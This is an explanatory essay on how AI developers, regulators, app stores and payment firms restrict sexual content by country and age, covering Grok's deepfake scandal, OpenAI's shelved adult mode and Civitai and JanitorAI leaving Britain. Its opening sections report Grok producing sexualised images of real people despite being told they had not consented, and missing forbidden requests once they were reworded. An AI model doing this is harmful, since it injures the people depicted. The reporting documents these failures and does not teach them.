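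To test whether a lack of consent made any difference, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs and told Grok that they showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to any editing. Reuters says they added in some cases that the person was shy or had suffered abuse. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok still complied with requests when told the subjects had not consented, while Meta's Llama model refused such prompts.

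These failures happened mainly because Grok did not recognise forbidden requests when they were reworded, and because xAI had restricted some ways of reaching the tool but left others open. Very little of the problem came from failing to locate users. The Verge's reporters were in Britain and were not hiding it, and Grok's refusals of the obvious prompts suggest that the British rule was active.

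Srivastava reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, asked how Grok would know whether a picture showed a real person. The safest approach is to assume that any person in an uploaded photograph is real and refuse to sexualise the image. This would occasionally block a user who had uploaded a generated character, but it would not affect erotica that starts from a written description. Names need a separate check, since a user can ask for a celebrity without uploading anything.

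Reports of abuse continued for months. In the spring, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted publicly on X in the previous month, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. X had, however, blocked the worst requests, according to the same article. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a June investigation that found explicit fakes of famous women still on Grok's platform.

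Apple had been pressing xAI in private. According to a letter described in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), Apple found that both X and Grok broke its App Store rules, demanded a plan for moderating content, rejected xAI's first fix and threatened to remove Grok. Apple's rules apply wherever it sells apps, so it could demand the kind of worldwide change on images of real people that no single government had the authority to order.

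### How the bans ended

The three South-East Asian bans were short. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access to Grok in the second half of January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February. The Philippines lifted its ban after the developer agreed to remove the image-manipulation tools that had worried Philippine officials. Malaysia's regulator was satisfied that X had introduced the safety measures it required and said it would keep monitoring them. Indonesia lifted its ban conditionally after X sent a letter setting out steps to prevent misuse, and it reserved the right to reimpose the ban after further violations.

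The published terms dealt mainly with misuse and illegal content. They do not show whether xAI agreed to stop producing erotica about fictional adults for users in Indonesia, where that is also illegal. If it did not agree to this, Indonesia accepted a remedy for the abuse of real people but left its pornography ban largely unenforced against Grok. Nobody seems to have published a test of what Grok's adult setting now allows in Indonesia.

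### Britain's restrictions on invented adults

The clearest evidence that Grok's erotica varies by country comes from Britain. In an October 2026 update on its work with X, Ofcom described two changes that SpaceXAI made after discussions with the regulator. The company now stops people with British IP addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with standalone Grok's image generator. It has also stopped its companions, including Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

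Ofcom said the purpose was to protect children in Britain from pornography, but both restrictions apply to everyone. An adult in London who is willing to prove her age still cannot get a pornographic picture of two fictional adults from Grok or have an explicit conversation with Ani.

British law required only an age check. SpaceXAI could presumably have run one, because X already does so in Britain. According to the same Ofcom update, X now consistently blocks accounts that have not completed an age check from seeing material labelled as pornography. A British adult can therefore verify her age and watch pornography on X, but its sister company, SpaceXAI, will not let her generate any.

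Neither Ofcom nor the company has explained why SpaceXAI chose a complete block. It may have been the cheapest way to satisfy the regulator. Aylo had made a similar choice with Pornhub. A national law that required only an age check led to a ban for adults on one of the largest AI services, and the company could describe the change as complying with British rules.

The restrictions match the law more closely in how they treat different media. The Act's age-check duty exempts written stories from Grok's ordinary chatbot, and Ofcom did not mention any limit on them, so the adult in London can perhaps still get such stories. The exemption probably does not cover Ani's voice. It might cover typed chats with Ani, but SpaceXAI appears to have blocked those too.

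The image restriction depends on IP addresses, so VPN users may avoid it and visitors to Britain are subject to it. Ofcom did not say how the company identifies "UK users" of the companions. It said it would monitor the restrictions, but it has not published a test of them. Journalists' findings in January are a reason not to assume that the restrictions work reliably.

### The investigations

Ofcom's investigation of X has been slower. It began in January and covered illegal images of adults and children, as well as children's access to pornography (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In October, Ofcom dropped the question of children's access for the time being because X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. It made no finding on whether X had broken the law on that point. The rest of the investigation covers illegal content, including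 intimate images made without consent, and how X handled reports of it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open at the start of December, with no provisional decision.

Ofcom could not investigate how people created illegal images on the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The company's changes to that service came from negotiation, so there is no formal ruling that other developers could study or challenge.

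The European Commission has also been investigating X since January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. She also finds that X's risk reports had never assessed Grok. If so, X skipped the step at which it might have noticed the risk of adding an image-editing button to a network full of other people's photographs.

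European legislators moved faster than the Commission. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudifier" systems, which produce fake sexual pictures of recognisable people without their consent. Companies may not sell or operate such systems anywhere in the Union, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep them away from users, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports. The ban does not cover erotica about invented adults. All 27 member states therefore share one rule on sexual fakes of real people, but each can still make its own law on pornography.

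In November 2026, several people sued over naked images that they say Grok made from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). The courts have not yet decided those claims.

### Whether location should matter

Groups that work with victims immediately objected to X's geoblock. The British online safety charity SWGfL titled its response *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group that also opposes pornography in general, criticised the geographical limits in *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. It described how Grok had produced sexualised pictures of Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, including a picture that showed her at 14. If it is wrong to do this to her,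 it is wrong whether the person making the request is in London or in a country that has not yet passed a law against it.

Musk replied that Grok's "operating principle" is to obey the law of any given country or state, according to Social Media Today. This principle has a serious argument behind it, even if he was also defending a popular product. Countries disagree about sex, and a company has no mandate to settle the matter for all of them. National law at least comes from an authority that the people it binds can recognise, and in democracies they can change the law. Regulators accept much the same limit on their own power. When Ofcom opened its case, it said that the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere see, according to Mann.

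For images of real people, the argument fails because X checks the location of the person making the request rather than the person pictured. Suppose a man in a country with no law on such images asks Grok to show a former colleague, who lives in Manchester, in her underwear. The geoblock allows the request because of his IP address. British law was meant to protect her, but X applies it only to requests from Britain. Grok can't check her location either, because the request includes her face or name but not her IP address. If he posts the image on X, the platform can hide it from British users, but her relatives in Canada can still see it. To protect her, X has to apply the same rule to requests from every country.

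Relying on national law also means waiting for it. Britain's offence of creating such images took effect after the scandal, and the EU's ban almost a year after it. The laws also differ in ways that matter to victims. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, notes that the EU, unlike Britain and the United States, sets no fixed deadline for removing a reported image. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) concludes that the world needs international rules. Those could take years to negotiate. A company can apply a single rule to its own model much sooner, and X did so for edited photographs within about three weeks of the start of the scandal.

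The appeal to national law is more persuasive for borderline pictures of real people. Musk posted generated images of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a bikini. They were childish but arguably political satire, which some countries protect more strongly than others. A worldwide rule could forbid nude or sexually posed pictures made without consent and leave pictures of politicians in swimwear to local law. But January's bikini pictures of private women also showed real people in swimwear, so the rule would have to distinguish mocking a public figure from degrading someone. Models that miss a forbidden request when its wording changes slightly are unlikely to make that distinction well, which is a practical reason to forbid both.

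Erotica about invented adults is different because it depicts no real person. It directly concerns only the user, the company and the state whose law covers them, and what that law allows depends partly on where the user is. Musk's country-by-country principle is defensible for this content, provided that the company knows the law and restricts no more than the law requires. SpaceXAI's British restrictions do not meet that condition, because the law would have let adults who prove their age keep what the company took away.

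## ChatGPT's planned adult mode: a rule based on age

Musk's rule for Grok changes by country, whereas OpenAI planned to vary ChatGPT's rule on erotica by the user's age. OpenAI announced this "adult mode" in October 2025, postponed it twice and shelved it in March 2026 without releasing it. Reporters still learned a good deal about how it would have worked and why OpenAI stopped.

### From announcement to pause

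Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan in a post on X. He said the company's existing rules made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people. In December, as OpenAI extended its age checks, it would allow more content, including "erotica for verified adults", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. He did not say how explicit the erotica could be. About two months earlier, when an interviewer asked him for an example of a temptation the company had resisted, Altman said it had not yet put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, according to 404 Media.

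*Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among the critics. In a second post, quoted by 404 Media, Altman replied, "But we are not the elected moral police of the world", and then compared the plan to the way society sets boundaries for R-rated films.

Altman was defending adults' freedom to choose, and he compared the restriction to film ratings, which are based on age. Out of context, the remark sounds like a refusal to impose one culture's morals on another. Film ratings are an awkward model for a worldwide rule, however, because countries rate films separately, and the same film may be open to teenagers in one country and restricted to adults in another.

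OpenAI postponed the December launch when Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to focus on the core ChatGPT experience, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, then told reporters that adult mode would come out in the first quarter of 2026. She said the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*.

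In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again without giving a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personalisation. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*).

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company told the newspaper it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. OpenAI confirmed only an indefinite hold, according to TechSpot, though some headlines called the plan dead and staff had reportedly discussed scrapping it.

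Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI does not appear to have announced one by December. The company has continued to separate users by age in other ways. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for 13- to 17-year-olds, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

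### Text only

Adult mode would have let users have erotic conversations with ChatGPT but not generate explicit images, audio or video. An OpenAI spokesperson described the content as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Futurism took this to mean something like the content of romance novels. It also reports that OpenAI promised to encourage users to seek real-world relationships.

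OpenAI does not seem to have explained publicly why it would start with text. Telepolis.pl's *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona* suggests the reason is legal, since many countries require strict age checks for pornographic images and video but treat written erotica more leniently. That fits British law but not the laws of Texas or Indonesia, which cover text too.

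Another plausible reason for the text-only design is that users could use an image generator to make explicit images of real people. Journalists reported the design in March, two months after the Grok scandal. OpenAI may have had both reasons, or it may have found text easier to finish.

### Guessing who is an adult

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in most countries in January 2026. The system assigns each account to an adult or an under-18 version of ChatGPT in roughly three steps:

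1. A model estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI has said that it considers things such as the age the user gave, how old the account is and what times of day the person is active.
2. If the model thinks the user is probably a minor, or cannot tell with confidence, ChatGPT applies the under-18 restrictions.
3. An adult whom the system has misplaced can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, a company that verifies identities, according to Reuters.

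The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* explains that, with about 100 million people under 18 using ChatGPT each week, this error rate could have let millions of them reach erotic chats. According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

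The Financial Times reported a slightly different figure. The Next Web gives it as an error rate of about 10 per cent of all users, while heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* gives it as more than 10 per cent. It probably measures something different from the 12 per cent figure, which counts only minors whom the system treats as adults. An error rate for all users also includes adults whom the system treats as teenagers.

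A rough calculation shows how many people such errors could affect. Reuters put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in January. If 100 million were minors and the system classed 12 per cent of them as adults, it would have let in 12 million minors. If it also misclassified 10 per cent of all users, it would have made 80 million mistakes, including 68 million adults wrongly restricted. The real numbers may be quite different, because the two error rates come from separate reports and may not describe the same month. But Tom's Guide did report that some adults complained that ChatGPT had mistaken them for teenagers.

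OpenAI could let fewer minors through by requiring more confidence before it treated an account as an adult's, but more adults would then be put in the under-18 version and have to send a selfie to an outside company to get erotica. On the same rough numbers, the 12 per cent of minors wrongly classed as adults would have held fewer than 2 per cent of all the accounts classed as adult. That would still have been 12 million people, although not all of them would have asked for erotica.

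It is unclear whether age prediction alone would have unlocked adult mode. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, and code in the ChatGPT app referred to a "Citron Mode" with age verification for users over 18, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI relied on prediction rather than strict identity checks. If OpenAI had required every user to show an identity document, the 12 per cent error would have mattered much less, because a minor misclassified as an adult would still have had to pass that check.

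Age is much harder for a service to infer than country. IP databases rarely get the country wrong unless the user is on a VPN. A service that restricts erotica by age must therefore either ask adults for much more personal information or make far more mistakes than one that restricts it by country.

### Why OpenAI stopped

One objection came from OpenAI's own council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and other experts. OpenAI had introduced the council only hours before Altman announced the plan for erotica, which surprised and annoyed some employees. When the company briefed the council in January 2026, every member opposed the plan, according to The Decoder.

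The council thought erotica from a chatbot could make users emotionally dependent on it and that minors would get around the age checks. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI nevertheless told the council that it intended to go ahead. At the time of the pause, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

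The objection about dependency is stronger for some kinds of erotica than others. A companion that flirts with someone every night for months could plausibly displace other relationships. OpenAI's employees had raised that concern, along with compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material. A single explicit short story seems less likely to displace relationships. OpenAI could have allowed stories and forbidden ongoing sexual role-play, though users would probably have tried to turn the stories into role-play.

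OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and The Next Web reports that getting them to produce it reliably was harder than expected. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The company also struggled to permit erotica while blocking scenes of sexual abuse, including the abuse of children.

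A model that refuses everything explicit only has to recognise sex, while one that writes erotica also has to track who the characters are, how old they are and whether they consent, even as a user changes the story over many messages. Differences in national law can make this harder. The Next Web describes the incest and bestiality scenes as illegal, but whether a written scene breaks the law depends on the country. A developer could avoid the question by blocking such scenes everywhere.

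The same difficulty would affect almost any policy that varies by country. A company that wants its model to write an erotic story in London but refuse in Jakarta needs a model that can write one safely and a prompt or filter that stops it in Jakarta. A worldwide ban requires neither, so it appeals to a company that expects to earn little from erotica.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", The Next Web reports. Altman had reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, but OpenAI was turning towards productivity tools and business customers. According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), Grok's recent production of child abuse images had also alarmed OpenAI's investors.

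Anonymous sources supplied most of the detail behind these reasons. In public, OpenAI mainly cited other priorities and the need for research, although The Decoder reported that the company also acknowledged in March that internal concerns and technical challenges had contributed. The reports agree fairly well, and none of the reasons has much to do with where users live. A fifteen-year-old can get past an age check in Houston or Tokyo, and an adult can become dependent on a chatbot in either city. If foreign obscenity law had been the main obstacle, OpenAI could have launched the mode in the United States and Britain and left it off elsewhere.

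The case is therefore weak evidence about cultural differences. It does not show that people in some countries would have rejected the mode, or that OpenAI found a country-by-country version unworkable. But a company can end up with a worldwide ban even if it does not think one is right. Adults in Houston and Jakarta now get the same refusal, although OpenAI says it would like to treat adults differently once it knows how.

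### What OpenAI said about place

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of countries for adult mode or an order in which they would get it. It never said publicly how it would treat countries that criminalise erotica. The reports that mention geography concern the age-prediction system. OpenAI tested the system in unnamed "select countries" and introduced it in the European Union several weeks later than elsewhere. OpenAI does adjust some other safety features by location. The warnings it shows to people who ask for child abuse material may vary by country, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*.

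The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives a better idea of what the company might have done. In the version of 27 October 2025, about two weeks after Altman's announcement, OpenAI (2025) still told its models not to generate erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. The rule covers text, audio and images. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model declines to be explicit but writes a milder version. A note adds that OpenAI is exploring how to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts" while keeping strict rules against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

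Every rule in the document has a level of authority. Three of the levels matter here:

- **Root** rules apply in every conversation, and no later instruction can change them. The ban on sexual content involving minors is one.
- **System** rules are ones that OpenAI can change for a particular product or kind of user. It gives age as an example of a relevant characteristic. The rule on erotica is at this level.
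- **Guidelines** are defaults that can give way to context, such as avoiding swear words unless the user wants a pirate's voice.

OpenAI could therefore have introduced adult mode by sending the model a different system message for adults, without rewriting its most basic rules. It could adapt the model's rules to a particular country in the same way.

In the document, OpenAI commits not to let localisation in products such as ChatGPT override any rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. The rule on erotica is above that level, so OpenAI may change it to comply with Indonesian law but not because it thinks Indonesians would disapprove. An adult in a country with conservative attitudes but no law against written erotica should get the same treatment as one in London.

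The Model Spec also requires ChatGPT to tell the user when it leaves something out because of local law, and to state in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. If adult mode had launched with a block in Indonesia, ChatGPT would have had to tell the adult in Jakarta that the law was the reason. No such notice is required now, because OpenAI's own rule forbids the story regardless of Indonesian law.

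These provisions leave some doubt about how adult mode would have worked. OpenAI refers to local law for "local deployments" of its models, and a single worldwide service may not count as a local deployment in each country where people use it. But OpenAI also says in the same passage that the applicable law may depend on where the user and the developer are, which suggests a broad reading of the term. The Shanghai request would probably not have arisen, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China.

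### What other developers publish

Other large developers' rules on sexual content make little reference to location. Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbids sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats, in the usage policy it introduced in September 2025. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids material made for pornography or sexual gratification, though Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

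Meta and Mistral, a French developer, have released models that others can run. Meta's April 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 bans sexual solicitation and the illegal supply of obscene material to minors, and it requires users to obey the law, but it does not forbid erotica by name. Mistral has released many models under Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no rules on what people generate. Mistral's hosted chatbot has separate terms.

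| Developer and document | Erotica about invented adults | Whether the rule varies by country |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (October 2025) | Forbidden, with exceptions for contexts such as art and science | Only where local law requires it |
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | Forbidden | No |
| Google, prohibited use policy (December 2024) | Forbidden if made for sexual gratification, with possible exceptions | No |
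| Meta, Llama 4 use policy (April 2025) | Not forbidden by name | Only through the duty to obey the law |
| Mistral, models under Apache 2.0 | No rule | No |

Anthropic and Google have little need for country-specific rules, because forbidding erotica everywhere already satisfies the countries that ban it. Meta and Mistral leave the matter to the business that runs the model, which has to find out where its customers are and what the law in each country allows. Meta does set rules by location for other purposes. In its Llama 4 policy, it withholds the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union.

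The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that OpenAI's large competitors will not be able to offer erotica either, and that smaller, more entrepreneurial companies will take the market. Grok is already an exception. But if she is mostly right, companies with fewer lawyers and less money for checking ages and locations will make many decisions about local rules.

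## Civitai and JanitorAI: leaving Britain and obeying card companies

Civitai and JanitorAI are two of the smaller companies that already serve people OpenAI and Google turn away. Civitai is an American website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Many of the models are small add-ons that let a general image generator draw a particular character, style or pose. JanitorAI hosts characters that its users write, and visitors role-play with them by text, often sexually.

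Civitai and JanitorAI blocked British users in late July 2025 because of the Online Safety Act. Three months earlier, payment companies had pushed Civitai to ban several kinds of legal content for users in every country.

### Why the two sites left Britain

Civitai shut out British users one minute before midnight UTC on 24 July 2025, just before the Act's child-protection duties took full effect. A Slashdot user, Shakes Fist, in *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, copied out the company's explanation, which lists the work the Act would require:

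- two legal risk assessments, one on illegal content and one on children's access;
- continuing records and audits;
- age checks;
- more moderation, including the removal of what British law calls extreme pornography.

Civitai expected this to take hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees, and said it could not afford the full-time legal team and extra moderators it would then need. Its staff would have had to work through an Act of more than 250 pages and over 3,000 pages of Ofcom guidance. They also did not expect the site to go unnoticed, because they had already met with the Home Office several times about its content.

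JanitorAI's *FAQ* (2025) attributes its block on Britain to the site's lack of age checks. JikGuard's *Some game firms are struggling with the complexities* quotes a blog post in which a JanitorAI staff member called Shep admitted, "I completely botched understanding what this thing actually requires". The article also quotes Wailes, who wrote a guide to the Act for games companies and had seen a number of small and mid-sized firms misjudge the work involved and block Britain while they read the guidance.

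Civitai overstated parts of the law. It described the age checks as biometric, but a site can also accept a credit card, as Pornhub did. It said the Act applied to any site a British user could open. Ofcom says a service must have a significant number of British users, target Britain, or be available there and pose a material risk of significant harm. Civitai also cited a £1.05 million fine on OnlyFans as an example of enforcement under the new Act, but Ofcom had investigated OnlyFans under older rules for video-sharing platforms.

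The complaint about cost is still fair. Legal advice costs much the same whether a site has ten thousand British users or ten million. Suppose compliance costs $50,000 a year and each British user brings in $2 (both figures are invented). The site needs 25,000 British users to cover that cost, before it pays for any age checks. The maximum fine is also harsher for small companies. It is £18 million or 10 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with revenue below £180 million faces a limit of £18 million, which may be more than it earns in a year. The rules are also still changing, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects full implementation only by mid-2027.

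The Act may have required less of JanitorAI than the company feared. Its role-play is typed, so the exemption for text-only pornography might have applied. The exemption would not cover explicit pictures of the characters, but JanitorAI could perhaps have hidden those from British users and kept the conversations. It would still have had to assess other risks to children. A company with more lawyers would probably have looked into the exemption before leaving Britain.

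Both companies instead blocked the whole site. A British user who wanted a Civitai model for drawing castles lost it along with the erotica.

Civitai does not seem to have returned. In its notice to British visitors, reproduced in a forum thread (*Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*), Civitai encourages them to contact their Member of Parliament and says it hopes to return. The only condition it gives is a better "regulatory climate". JanitorAI's help page, last updated in August 2025, gives no conditions for reopening, and it is unclear whether the company has reopened since.

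### What Ofcom expects of a company that leaves

Ofcom accepts a geoblock in place of the Act's safety measures if the company keeps it working and does not encourage people to get round it. Ofcom has applied these conditions in cases about sites far more dangerous than Civitai.

Ofcom (2025) investigated what four file-sharing services were doing to stop people sharing child abuse images, and closed the cases in October after the services blocked British IP addresses. An online suicide forum had also set up a block, but its landing page promoted ways round it. The forum removed that message after Ofcom intervened, and Ofcom kept the case open to see whether the block would last.

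Registered users in Britain could still log in without a VPN. In May 2026, Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000 for failing to protect people in Britain from illegal content, and the forum then blocked those logins. In July, Ofcom announced that it had exhausted its powers. People with VPNs could still get in, but Ofcom could find no further change that would make a real difference without affecting users in other countries, whom the Act does not cover.

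The forum's mistake matters for any chatbot service with accounts, because blocking the front page is not enough if existing members can still log in. But Ofcom accepts that some VPN users will get through, so its standard is much easier to meet than Utah's blocked provision, which made sites liable for every user whose location they got wrong.

JanitorAI may have come close to breaking the rule on workarounds. airhangerf15 shared the company's blog post on the forum Hacker News under the title *Tough news for our UK users*, and one commenter thought the post implied that British users could still get in through a VPN. That is weak evidence, and Ofcom does not appear to have acted on it.

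Blocking Britain also does not cancel penalties for earlier breaches. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) concerned the provider of Undress.cc, an AI site for making nude images of people. Itai Tech blocked Britain in response, but Ofcom still fined it £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. The pornography site Fapello had also blocked Britain by the time Ofcom fined its provider £630,000. Civitai reduced this risk by leaving just before the new duties began.

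Companies often leave Britain without a formal investigation. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) describes nine sites with violent or suicide-related content that changed after Ofcom contacted them. Two introduced age checks and seven blocked Britain. Ofcom presents both results as protecting children, and they are nearly equivalent for that purpose, but blocking also keeps adults from using a lawful service that age checks would let them use.

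Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) covers Novi's age checks for its companion chatbot, Joi.com, and its possible failure to make and keep a written record of whether children were likely to use the service. Both duties come from the part of the Act about services where users can share content with each other. Ofcom had announced no outcome by late November 2026. A decision could show other companion services which of their features bring them under those duties.

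### How payment companies changed Civitai

In April 2025, Civitai announced new bans after pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and other "mind-altered states", firearms pointed at people, and fetishes involving urine, vomit, menstruation or nappies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people making money from content that used real people's likenesses, and made such content harder to find.

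American law allows most pictures of this kind if they show only fictional adults, although a jury might find some obscene. Civitai could have hidden the pictures only in countries that forbid them, but it removed them for everyone because it risked losing card payments for the whole site.

Civitai lost its card processor despite the concessions. In May 2025 it announced that the processor was leaving because it did not want to support explicit AI-generated content. Civitai banned models of real people altogether that month, while it looked for new payment partners.

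Card-network rules usually reach a website in four steps:

1. A network such as Visa or Mastercard sets rules for the banks that belong to it.
2. An acquiring bank, which collects card payments on behalf of businesses, has to make those businesses follow the rules. The network can fine the bank if it fails.
3. A payment processor, such as Stripe, connects the website to the bank. It includes the network's rules in its contract with the website and may add its own.
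4. The website removes the material or loses the ability to take cards.

The website often doesn't deal directly with the card network, so it may not learn whether the network, the bank or the processor objected. Each company in the chain also has a reason to interpret the rules cautiously. A bank, for example, earns a small fee on each sale, but one disputed website could cost it a large fine.

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, on "brand-damaging" transactions, bars the sale of anything that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". Its examples include images of non-consensual sex and bestiality, and it also covers any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable. The wording on offensiveness and artistic value resembles two parts of the *Miller* test for obscenity, but Mastercard decides what breaks the rule, rather than a local jury, and applies the rule wherever it does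 business.

Mastercard's examples do not include nappies or hypnosis. The public record does not show whether a processor or bank added these categories, or whether Civitai banned them to be safe.

### Steam and itch.io

Two computer game shops, Steam and itch.io, faced similar pressure in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving the shops because they sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse.

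Steam, owned by the American company Valve, is the largest shop for PC games. In mid-July it added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, "in particular, certain kinds of adult only content". Valve then withdrew hundreds of games, many with incest themes. It explained that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying other products on Steam.

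Itch.io, a much smaller shop that independent developers use, went further. On 24 July, the day Civitai left Britain, it hid all its adult games and books from search and browsing while it reviewed them. Many creators whose work had nothing to do with rape or incest lost most of their visitors without warning. About a week later itch.io began to restore free adult works, but kept paid ones hidden while it looked for a processor that would accept them. According to itch.io, Stripe would not support content made for sexual gratification and attributed this to its banking partners.

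A large shop could remove selected games and keep selling other erotica. Itch.io had fewer staff to sort through its catalogue, so it hid everything first and checked afterwards. Small AI companies would probably have to do the same, and they also have the problem of predicting what a model will produce.

### The card companies' account

Mastercard said on 1 August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game site. It said it allowed all lawful purchases but required businesses to prevent unlawful ones, including purchases of illegal adult content. Visa responded to complaints by saying that it did not make moral judgements about legal purchases.

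Valve disputed this, saying Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had dealt with the processors and their banks instead. Valve had told the processors that Steam tried to sell any game that was legal. The processors rejected that policy, citing Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 and the risk to its brand.

Both accounts could be accurate. Mastercard may never have looked at any of the games, while banks that feared a fine applied its rule more broadly than Mastercard would have. But Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets it reject any material it finds unacceptable. It could rewrite the rule if it wants legality to be the test.

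The networks have reasons to be careful. Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after *The New York Times* reported on videos of child abuse on the site. In 2022 a federal judge in California allowed a woman to pursue a claim against Visa over videos posted there of her as a child. A card company could reasonably fear another lawsuit, which is a good reason to demand strict controls on pictures of real people but a much weaker one for banning drawings or stories about invented adults.

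### App stores

Apple and Google also set rules on sexual content for most of the world. Apple's guidelines for developers forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material", which they define to include explicit descriptions as well as images. A companion app that existed mainly for typed erotica would break the guidelines, even in countries where it was legal. Google Play bans pornography and services intended to be sexually gratifying, with some allowance for apps that have a wide catalogue of books or videos.

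Apple has enforced its rules on sexual content unevenly, since Grok's sexual companion Ani was available in an iPhone app. A service that cannot get into the app stores can still run as a website, but that is harder without card payments. The European Union's competition rules have also weakened Apple's control by making it allow other app stores on iPhones there. In February 2025, one of those stores began offering a pornography app called Hot Tub. Apple objected but could not keep the app off European iPhones just because it found the content distasteful.

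### One country's law and everyone's card

Steam had already dealt with a national law on sexual content in Germany, where adults may have pornography but websites must use strict age checks to keep children out. In December 2020, Steam's owner, Valve, began withholding games with adults-only sexual content from customers in Germany instead of introducing such checks. The games stayed on sale elsewhere. Like Civitai's British users, adults in Germany lost access to legal material, but they could still use the rest of the shop.

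Valve stayed in Britain and, in August 2025, began requiring British customers to keep a valid credit card on their account to see pages for adult games. Only adults can get a credit card, so the card serves as proof of age.

The table compares how these companies responded to law and to payment firms.

| Company and date | Source of the pressure | What it withheld | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, December 2020 | German law on age checks | Games with adults-only sexual content | Germany |
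| Civitai, April 2025 | Payment processors | Several categories of sexual and other content | Everywhere |
| Steam, July 2025 | Processors citing Mastercard's rule | Hundreds of games | Everywhere |
| Itch.io, July 2025 | Payment processors | All adult works from search, later mainly paid ones | Everywhere |
| Civitai and JanitorAI, July 2025 | Online Safety Act | The whole service | Britain |

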